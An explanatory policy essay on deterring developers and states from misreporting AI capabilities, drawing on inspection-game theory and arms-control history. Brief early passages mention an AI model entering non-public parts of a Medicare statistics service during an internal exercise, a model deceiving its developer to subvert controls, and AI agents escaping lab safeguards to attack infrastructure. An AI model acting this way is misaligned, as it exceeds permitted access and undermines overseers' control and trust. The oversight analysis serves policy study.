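# Making it costly for states and developers to misreport AI capabilities

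## What do states and AI developers report about their AI, and why might they misreport it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems report such things as how much computing went into a model, what it can do and who uses it. Governments have begun to make a few such statements to each other. A declaration is a statement that a developer or state makes about its own AI to a regulator, a treaty partner or the public. Misreporting means knowingly or recklessly making a declaration that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that matters. Those who rely on declarations often cannot check them, because the evidence is on the declarer's own computers and protected by commercial or military secrecy. Arms inspectors, tax authorities and financial regulators face the same problem, and they usually try to ensure that anyone caught lying loses more than they gained.

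Distrust can prevent rival states from reaching any agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because limiting its AI alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage.

### Training runs, evaluations and deployments

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, plus the code that uses them. A training run is the computation that sets or later adjusts those numbers. Engineers measure its size in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would therefore take about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs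 roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so 30,000 of them would take nearly four months to do this training run.

Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because it is a single number that developers know early. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's safety law, SB 53, applies from 10²⁶ FLOP and the safety duties in the EU's AI Act apply from 10²⁵. But training compute measures the size of a training run and gives only a rough indication of what the resulting model can do.

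Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things. A tester might give the model a copy of a company network and count how often it breaks in. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to hack will score zero on a hacking test even if it is capable of hacking. The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can comply with the Act, therefore asks that evaluators have adequate staff, computing power and access, where appropriate to a version of the model with minimal guardrails. It also recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. Leaving out any of these can lower the score and make the model seem less dangerous than it is.

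Deploying a model means putting it to use, either in a public product or only inside the developer's company, where it writes code or does research and no outsider sees it. A model used only internally can still affect outside systems. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

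Most declarations about AI concern one of these three things. Some invented but realistic examples:

- On a training run, a developer tells the EU's AI Office that its new model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the threshold.
- On an evaluation, it tells a government that the model failed to break into a test network in all of 200 attempts.
- On deployment, it tells the public that only 300 of its own engineers use the model, and that no copy can reach the open internet without a person's approval.

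Time affects claims about training, test results and deployment differently. The amount of computing power used in a finished training run can't change. An evaluator can repeat a test later, given the same model and enough effort. A claim about deployment stays true only while the developer maintains the arrangement, which it can change the day after an inspector leaves.

### Four ways to arrive at the same wrong number

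Suppose the model in the first example actually took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it over the EU's threshold. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 8 × 10²⁴ of that, and later training on automatically scored tasks used the other 4 × 10²⁴. How could the regulator come to believe that the total was only 8 × 10²⁴?

A developer that knows its model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train may report a lower total, which is a false statement. If the form asks for every stage of training, the developer may leave out the second stage, which is an omission. It may also write that "pretraining took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP", answer only what it was asked, and let the reader take that figure for the total. This statement is true but misleading because it is selective. Finally, the developer may report the same figure by honest error. Its engineers may have counted their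 chip-hours correctly but assumed that the chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed when they ran at 45 per cent, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ × 30/45 = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The regulator cannot tell from the number alone which of these happened. Even so, I think most enforcement officials would say it is a mistake to punish all of them alike and leave developers to worry about accuracy.

Fines deter people who weigh them against the gain from misreporting. An engineer who used the wrong chip speed in good faith never made that calculation, so a heavier fine mostly just encourages a little more care. It can also discourage corrections. If a developer discovers its own mistake and would be fined as much for correcting it as for an exposed lie, it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Where reporting is voluntary, it may stop reporting or give only vague ranges. Fining honest errors at the full rate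 also weakens deterrence, which depends on how much more a liar can expect to lose than an honest declarer.

States and developers that lie could claim they made an honest mistake. But recklessness also counts as misreporting, so a developer that never measured its chips' speed and chose a convenient figure can't use this excuse. Honest errors should also fall on both sides of the truth. A single error that puts a model below a legal threshold proves little, but six in a row that all benefit the developer are hard to explain by chance.

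### Who gains from which lie

Which direction is profitable depends on who is listening. Overstatement means claiming more capability than exists, and understatement means claiming less.

| Speaker | Audience | Direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Investors and customers | Overstates capability | Funding and sales |
| Developer | Regulator | Understates danger, or the size of a training run | Fewer duties, earlier release |
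| Developer | Public | Understates incidents | Reputation, less pressure for new rules |
| Developer using restricted chips | Government that controls chip exports | Understates computing power | Keeps its supply of chips |
| State | Rival state | Understates strength | Avoids alarming the rival, or hides a breach of an agreement |
| State | Rival state | Overstates strength | Deters the rival, bargains from a better position |

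A developer usually describes the same model to several of these audiences at once. Its sales staff may promise customers an agent that does a senior engineer's work while its safety staff tell a regulator that the agent cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Comparing the two statements is an easy but weak check, because both can be literally true if the safety testers did little to elicit the model's capabilities.

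Competition can give developers a reason to understate danger. Baker and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading companies rushed products out, suppressed whistleblowers and in some cases fell short of promises to invest in safety. These reports are evidence of competitive pressure and broken promises, but they do not show that the companies filed false declarations. Developers can also have a reason to overstate danger, since a frightening capability is impressive and they may gain by advertising it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, recounts that the Trump administration has accused developers of "doomerism". A regulator therefore cannot assume that every error about danger will be an understatement.

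The row on chips reflects an ongoing dispute. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. If a Chinese developer truthfully declared a large training run on rented chips overseas, the US government might use that information to cut off its access to the data centre.

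States have reasons both to understate and to overstate their AI capabilities. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan with similar ambitions. When both sides describe AI as this kind of contest, a state that is ahead may hide its lead to avoid provoking a rival into catching up, and a state that is behind may bluff, as Nikita Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Overstatement is in one respect easier to test, because the rival can ask for a demonstration. To expose understatement, the rival has to show that a model can do something its owner says it cannot.

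### Who receives the reports at the end of 2026

Developers covered by SB 53 report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The largest also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms. Starting on 1 January 2027, New York will also require developers to report incidents, within 72 hours.

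As Kodama and Chen describe them, these rules leave much for the developer to decide. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that looks less hard will find fewer incidents, and find them later. If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, that can be a reportable incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception, and someone at the company has to say which it was.

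Al-Sayed describes a looser federal system, in which Washington only encourages companies to give it models before release and does little independent testing. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The public gets what developers publish, including the safety frameworks that California requires large developers to post on their websites.

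### The US–China incident channel

States declare far less to one another. The main example is a hotline for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. During talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping took it up at their summit in Washington a few days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The American text is nearly the same but refers to "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

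Such a channel could reduce the danger if AI agents escape a laboratory's weak safeguards and break into another country's power grid, or into systems entangled with its nuclear command. The victim would see an attack, and a prompt, credible message that nobody ordered it might prevent retaliation.

Al-Sayed compares the plan with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement and still carry arms control notifications around the clock. The comparison reveals a weakness, because governments own the missiles they report on, while the most advanced AI models belong to companies. Washington may know only what a developer has told it, so a notice to Beijing depends on both the developer and the US government, each of which has its own reasons to distort the facts. Even an honest government could unknowingly pass on a company's lie.

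The agreement also provides no way to catch this. Lonergan notes that it has no verification or enforcement mechanisms and classes it with confidence-building measures, the voluntary, non-binding steps rivals take to try to reduce misunderstanding. EconoTimes reported that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. The missing threshold matters most for misreporting because, until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, a state that stays silent about one has not omitted anything it promised to report.

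Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks mentions no progress on the incident channel. Another meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if the channel worked, a state that had ordered a cyberattack could use it to report the attack as an accident caused by a runaway model. To check that claim, the victim would need internal records from the other country's developer, and the September agreement does not entitle it to them.

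## How likely must detection be for lying to stop paying?

Suppose a developer could make $200 million by releasing a model early, but only if it tells the regulator that the model is less capable than it is. Whether this lie pays depends on how likely the regulator is to discover it and what the developer would lose if caught. The standard analysis comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit crimes if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else.

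### The break-even point

Call the gain from the lie g, the penalty F, and the detection probability p. Detection may cost the liar its gain as well as the penalty, for instance because the regulator withdraws the model before it earns anything. The lie is then worth (1 − p)g − pF on average. Honesty is worth zero by comparison, so it pays when

p > g / (g + F).

If the developer keeps the gain and only pays the penalty, as in Becker's own formula, the lie is worth g − pF. Honesty then pays when

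p > g / F.

With a gain of $200 million, the detection probability has to exceed these values:

| Penalty | Liar loses the gain | Liar keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.5% | Unattainable |
| $100 million | 67% | Unattainable |
| $1 billion | 17% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A penalty smaller than the gain from lying can't deter anyone who gets to keep that gain, even if detection is certain. Taking the gain away therefore matters most when penalties are small and hardly matters when they are huge.

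In these formulas, p is the chance that a liar is penalised, which is lower than the chance that an inspector checks the declaration. If a regulator checks half of all declarations, finds 60 per cent of the lies among them, and successfully imposes a penalty in two thirds of those cases, p is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 20 per cent. Deterrence also depends on the developer's estimate of p, which may be far from the true value.

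The formulas assume that the developer cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that a larger penalty deters people who dislike risk more than an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction does, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. He took American data on seven major felonies as evidence that offenders liked risk. Nobody has comparable data on AI executives, though people who stake a company on one training run are probably not very averse to risk.

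Inspections cost money and fines mostly don't, so Becker's argument points towards inspecting very rarely and imposing enormous fines, as long as those being inspected aren't risk-seeking. A 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 20 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine. But the regulator may behave differently when the fine is bigger, and the bigger fine may never actually be paid.

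### Why a higher fine may only reduce inspections

So far p has been a fixed number, but a regulator chooses how often to check and would rather not spend its budget checking honest companies. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A check costs $5 million and always exposes a lie. An undetected lie does $500 million of harm, while a detected one does none because the regulator steps in early. The developer's gain is $200 million, which it loses on detection, and the fine is $1 billion. The payoffs in millions of dollars are:

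| | Developer is honest | Developer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator checks | Regulator −5, developer 0 | Regulator −5, developer −1,000 |
| Regulator does not check | Regulator 0, developer 0 | Regulator −500, developer +200 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the developer is always honest, the regulator stops checking, so the developer starts lying and the regulator starts checking again. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), each side chooses randomly between its two options. Each side's probabilities must make the other indifferent between its options, because a player who preferred one would always choose it.

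The developer is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly when 200(1 − p) = 1,000p, where p is the probability of a check, so the regulator checks with probability 1/6, the 17 per cent in the earlier table. Checking costs the regulator 5 whether or not the developer lies, and not checking costs it 500 times the chance of a lie. The regulator is indifferent between the two when that chance is 5/500, or 1 per cent.

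If the fine doubles to $2 billion, the inspection rate falls to 200/2,200, or 9 per cent, but developers still lie 1 per cent of the time. The regulator's calculation determines the rate of lying, and it does not include the fine. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, made this argument about criminals and police. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the same result with two richer models, including one in which each side is uncertain about the other. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each player's incentives change only the other player's behaviour. In this game, the way to reduce lying is to make checks cheaper. At $2.5 million per check, the rate of lying drops to half a per cent.

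That surprising conclusion depends a good deal on what the inspector wants. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analysed ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. An AI regulator that kept its fines would have a similar reason to keep inspecting, but also a reason to report violations that hadn't happened.

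The experimental evidence doesn't settle the matter. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, found that fines deterred violations in a laboratory inspection game, but standard theory predicted this for their version of the game, so the result is weak evidence against Tsebelis. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, argue that punishment deters because people don't work through the other side's reasoning as the theory requires. Large developers and regulators employ people to do that reasoning, so they may come closer to the theory than laboratory volunteers do. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a reply to Tsebelis that rebuilt the game from mainly British research, concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending, but less reliably than rewards for people who obey the law.

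### An inspector who commits in advance

The regulator can do much better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. If it commits to checking a random 17 per cent of declarations, just above 1/6, lying loses money on average, so the developer is honest. Inspections then cost the regulator 0.17 × $5 million, or $850,000, per declaration. Without commitment, inspections and undetected lies together cost it $5 million per declaration. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved more generally, in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, that a player who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides move at once. Commitment also makes higher fines useful again. With a $2 billion fine, an inspection rate just above 9 per cent would be enough.

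But the announcement has to be believable. Once every developer is honest, each $5 million check will look like a waste to a finance ministry. A law that fixes the minimum rate, with a protected budget and a public draw, would make the checks harder to cut. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studied how an inspecting authority's ability to commit affects its policy in a model without fines or other payments. An authority that can commit fully inspects some declarants at random and rewards those whose reports prove true. If it has only limited commitment, its best policy includes no random inspection.

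A developer that knows how many inspections to expect can also lie safely after the last one. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) worked out the best schedule for an inspector with fewer visits than time periods. If the inspector has one visit a year, the developer makes four quarterly declarations, and the penalty is five times the gain from lying, von Stengel's formula gives a 1/9 chance of a visit in each of the first three quarters and a 2/3 chance in the last. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the developer stays honest until the visit. But in one year out of three, the visit comes before the final quarter, and the developer can lie safely for the rest of the year.

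A separate random draw every quarter would avoid this. With a 17 per cent chance of a visit each time, the inspector would make about 0.7 visits a year on average, fewer than under the fixed schedule, and the developer could never rule out a visit in any quarter. The inspector's workload would be unpredictable, though, because some years would have two or three visits.

### What limits the size of a penalty

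*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) caps the penalty in its model at the offender's wealth, because nobody can pay more than they have. If a court can seize only $100 million from a start-up, a nominal fine of $1 billion deters no more than a fine of $100 million, and the detection probability needed to deter lying rises from 17 to 67 per cent. Fining every lie the maximum also leaves a developer that has decided to lie with no reason to keep the lie small.

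Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe. Eighteenth-century English law prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but courts seldom carried it out. A government might well hesitate to impose a fine that would bankrupt its leading AI company. If raising a fine from $1 billion to $10 billion cuts the chance that a liar pays from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected penalty falls from $200 million to $100 million.

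Delay weakens a penalty too. A developer that discounts the future at 20 per cent a year treats a $1 billion fine due in five years as about $400 million today. If it gains $200 million by lying and keeps the money when caught, deterring it takes a 50 per cent chance of detection instead of 20 per cent. The gain may also grow in the meantime, as in Avenhaus's model of nuclear and chemical plants, where a violator's profit rises with the time until detection. Suppose a false declaration earns $200 million a year and an audit is certain to expose it after six years. The developer will have made $1.2 billion by then, so a $1 billion fine would not deter it.

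### A lower penalty for those who correct themselves

Kaplow and Shavell argue that an offender who comes forward before anyone has found the offence should pay the expected penalty, pF, or slightly less. If a liar faces a 20 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine, it should be able to correct its declaration and pay $200 million. This makes lying no more attractive, because the liar expects to lose the same amount either way. The regulator saves the cost of investigating those who confess, and a liar that dislikes risk will prefer the certain payment.

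This calculation assumes the liar keeps its gain. If the developer would lose its $200 million gain whether it was caught or corrected its report, staying silent is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −$40 million. The penalty for correcting should then be about $40 million, on top of the lost gain.

The discount for confessing should shrink as evidence builds up. Once investigators have seized the training logs and the chance of proving the case has risen to 80 per cent, a developer that confesses but keeps its gain should pay $800 million. A flat amnesty would let developers lie, collect the gain, and confess when the inspectors arrived. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade anyone to confess. They argued that even under a better scheme some offenders would stay silent, because they may underestimate the risk, not know that they have broken a rule,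 or know that they are unlikely to be caught.

That model covers a single act. For continuing obligations, such as keeping a model off the open internet, *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) found that the inspector's best policy includes suspending inspections while the other side admits that it is out of compliance. Inspections would reveal nothing new during that time, and suspending them rewards the admission.

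### Most alarms can be false

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 developers and other declarants file reports and 1 per cent of them cheat. A check that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest declarants would flag 90 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest declarants. Only 90 of the 585 flagged declarants, or about 15 per cent, would have cheated.

Fining everyone flagged would therefore punish more than five honest declarants for every cheat. Kaplow and Shavell show that such errors also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the effective penalty by the sum of the two error rates, here 10 per cent for missed cheats and 5 per cent for false alarms. If the fine is $1 billion and the liar keeps the gain even when caught, the regulator would have to check 23.5 per cent of declarations, instead of the 20 per cent needed without errors. Each honest declarant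 would face an expected fine of nearly $12 million.

A flag is better used as a reason to check again. If a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, 81 cheats and about 25 honest declarants fail both, so 77 per cent of those flagged twice are cheats. More cheats escape, since the two checks together catch 81 per cent of them instead of 90. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Two auditors who estimate a training run from the same wrong chip speed will make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimate is right.

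Successful deterrence raises the share of flags that are false. If only 0.1 per cent of declarants cheat, fewer than 2 per cent of flags from a single check are true. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every guilty party confesses, so the only people punished for false reports are innocent.

Regulators can also make a test less sensitive, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more cheating. In Avenhaus's model of treaty inspections with false alarms, full compliance is not an equilibrium if the inspector only chooses whether to verify. It is an equilibrium if the inspector always verifies and announces the test's false-alarm rate in advance. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected state still has no reason to cheat.

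### Does any of this apply to states?

The same threshold applies to states, even though they don't maximise money. Avenhaus derives it for a state that gains d from an undetected treaty violation and loses b from a detected one. Only the ratio of d to b matters, so neither has to be measured in dollars. If exposure would hurt a government five times as much as success would help it, the break-even detection probability is again 17 per cent.

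The assumption that detection wipes out the gain is harder to defend, because a state that has secretly trained a powerful model still has the model after inspectors find out. The probability of detection must then exceed g/F, and no amount of inspection will deter the state unless its losses from exposure (F) are greater than the model's value to it (g). A government that sees AI as a contest it must win may value the model very highly. Its rivals can only guess at that value, so they can't calculate how much inspection they need.

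No court can force a state to accept a penalty, either. The penalty F is whatever other governments decide to do, and sanctions or a renewed arms race would hurt them as well. If they find a violation, they may say little about it to save the agreement. If a government thinks there is one chance in three that its partners will act on proof, a 60 per cent chance of discovery deters it no more than a 20 per cent chance would if punishment were certain to follow. The officials who order the deception may also have left office by the time anyone finds it.

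Avenhaus argues that nobody can show that compliance is in a state's interest without working out what it would gain by cheating. This is a reply to arms control officials, who have long complained that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. The argument is sound, but it does not show how likely cheating is, and two rivals do not have 10,000 past declarations from which to estimate that. If the check described above flags a state's declaration, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise it to 15 per cent, while one that had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 95 per cent.

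## Do inspections on demand deter states from false declarations?

Rival states that can't estimate how likely the other is to cheat can still agree that each may send inspectors wherever it suspects cheating. Arms control negotiators call this a challenge inspection. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Member states declare their chemical weapons and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors routinely visit the declared sites. In a challenge inspection, the inspectors can go anywhere, including places a state left out of its declaration.

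### From the request to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the procedure, and a Verification Annex adds detail:

1. A state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council of 41 member states. It must supply the information behind its suspicion. It should first try to settle the matter by asking the other state, which has ten days to answer, but it keeps the right to go straight to an inspection.
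2. The council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It has no right to refuse the team. It may turn away an observer from the accusing state, but the final report will mention this.
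4. The two sides negotiate over what the inspectors may see. The annex allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site.
5. The team reports what it found and how far the state cooperated. All members receive the report. The council then considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay for the inspection.

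The negotiation in step 4 is about managed access, the rules that let inspectors check a site while its owner protects unrelated secrets. The owner may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a few buildings they pick at random. In return, the owner must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in other ways. Managed access suits chemistry well because a swab from a drain can show traces of nerve agent without revealing what else the factory makes.

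### Why has no state ever asked for one?

No state has requested a challenge inspection in more than 29 years, though the OPCW announced the completion of a trial run in the United States in 2001.

Syria's case clearly shows that a lack of requests for inspections does not mean the threat of inspection has stopped all cheating. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and in 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that its forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a member of breaking the ban on use. The threat of inspection may have kept other states honest, but there is no way to observe that.

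In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that states don't request inspections of a violator backed by a great power. Syria fits this pattern because Russia protected it. But Russia would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection. Its protection would have mattered later, when other states had to decide how to respond to the findings.

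The risks to the accuser explain more of why states hold back from requesting inspections. Handing over the evidence may expose a spy or reveal how good a satellite's camera is. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. With 12 hours' notice and 108 hours of negotiation, a guilty state may have five days to clean up. These risks would also explain why, in the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma. The coalition instead bombed Syria a week after the attack.

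A right to inspect deters very little if it is too expensive to use. In the inspection game described earlier, when a check cost $5 million, the rate of lying was 1 per cent. If checking also loses the accuser a spy and starts a diplomatic row, and the accuser would pay $250 million to avoid both, a check costs 51 times as much and the rate of lying rises to 51 per cent.

### What access exposed in North Korea and Iraq

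Inspectors have caught states in false declarations under other agreements. In May 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and took samples of its waste. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and more americium then forms at a known rate as some of the plutonium decays, so inspectors can use the amount of americium to date the separation. The samples indicated several separations over about three years. The declared plutonium also didn't match the waste it had supposedly come from, which suggested that there was undeclared plutonium.

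The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both, which it can do without a complaint from a member state. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal but still kept inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had run. The inspectors had proved that the declaration was false, but they could not establish how much plutonium was missing from it.

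Iraq had less power to refuse inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and gave inspectors wide powers to search. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 guards kept inspectors out of a site, but the inspectors photographed lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from it. Within weeks Iraq admitted to enriching uranium.

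The biological weapons programme stayed hidden for four more years. Inspectors visited its main factory, Al-Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq told them the factory made animal feed. Trade records later showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents, though not weapons. A month later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Iraq handed over a large store of documents. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the discovery to this defection, a chance result of a family quarrel, but the trade records also deserve some credit.

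In both countries, inspectors did best when they could use laboratory samples, satellite pictures, trade records or information from an insider to decide where to look. Without such leads, they could walk through a weapons factory and mistake it for a feed plant.

Iraq also shows that a refusal can mislead. Coe and Vaynman report that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at the office in charge of both concealing weapons and protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 invasion.

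Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose a government puts the chance that another state is cheating at 50 per cent, and 90 per cent of cheating states would refuse an inspection. If only 10 per cent of honest states would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 90 per cent. If 60 per cent of honest states would refuse because they have other secrets to protect, a refusal raises it only to 60 per cent.

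### Inspectors who never leave

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, used a different method. For thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the lorries that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the inspectors were always there, neither country had to accuse the other to get an inspection, and factory staff had no warning of one.

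However, the inspectors watched only one factory. The United States had first proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators settled on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but cheating would have required a second production line elsewhere, which is slow and expensive to build and hard to keep secret. The inspectors left in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it with a new missile.

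The Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, suggests that Votkinsk was typical of two-party treaties in that one party inspected the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to such treaties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. Two-party treaties use inspectors from an international organisation 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 per cent for treaties among many states. Organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance are in two-party treaties.

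These figures describe what negotiators agreed to, which may differ from what caught cheats. Several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so the 99 mechanisms amount to fewer than 99 independent cases. The pattern still makes sense, since two states can manage mutual visits but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements.

### Could a computer make the accusation?

For a future AI treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international monitoring network that would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. This would remove much of the political risk that has kept states from using the chemical weapons procedure. The automatic trigger also resembles the advance commitment that made inspections effective in the earlier game.

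Most alarms would still be false. Suppose the network monitors 2,000 data centres, two of which are secretly training a forbidden model. If it flags 90 per cent of cheating sites and 1 per cent of honest ones in a year, inspectors will make about 22 visits, 20 of them to honest sites. That may be tolerable, and even useful, because a visit is less insulting when most visits find nothing.

Using an algorithm to trigger inspections raises other problems that are harder to solve. A state that knows the trigger level can keep its activity just below it. Much of the data would come from the states under suspicion, which would not report usage from a secret data centre. A state can also turn away the inspectors, as North Korea turned away the IAEA.

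### When an inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often also help the inspecting side to win a war or an arms race. Their model has two conditions. Suppose a state can pay k to arm secretly, with a chance q of succeeding in a given period. Success would leave it better off by G than being caught and punished. The most that its rival can offer for compliance is S, the saving from avoiding an arms race or war. The state loses this reward if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and monitoring detects the attempt, which has probability p. Leaving out discounting, the state complies if

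[q + p(1 − q)]S ≥ qG − k.

With invented values of k = 1, G = 50 and S = 10, the detection probability must be at least 33 per cent if q is 10 per cent, and at least 87.5 per cent if q is 20 per cent. A rival therefore needs a higher detection probability when a state can arm faster in secret.

The other condition is that inspections must not reveal so much that the rival would do better by attacking or building more weapons than by keeping the agreement. If preventing cheating requires a higher detection probability than is safe for the inspected state, no agreement is possible. If inspections reveal nothing of military value, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

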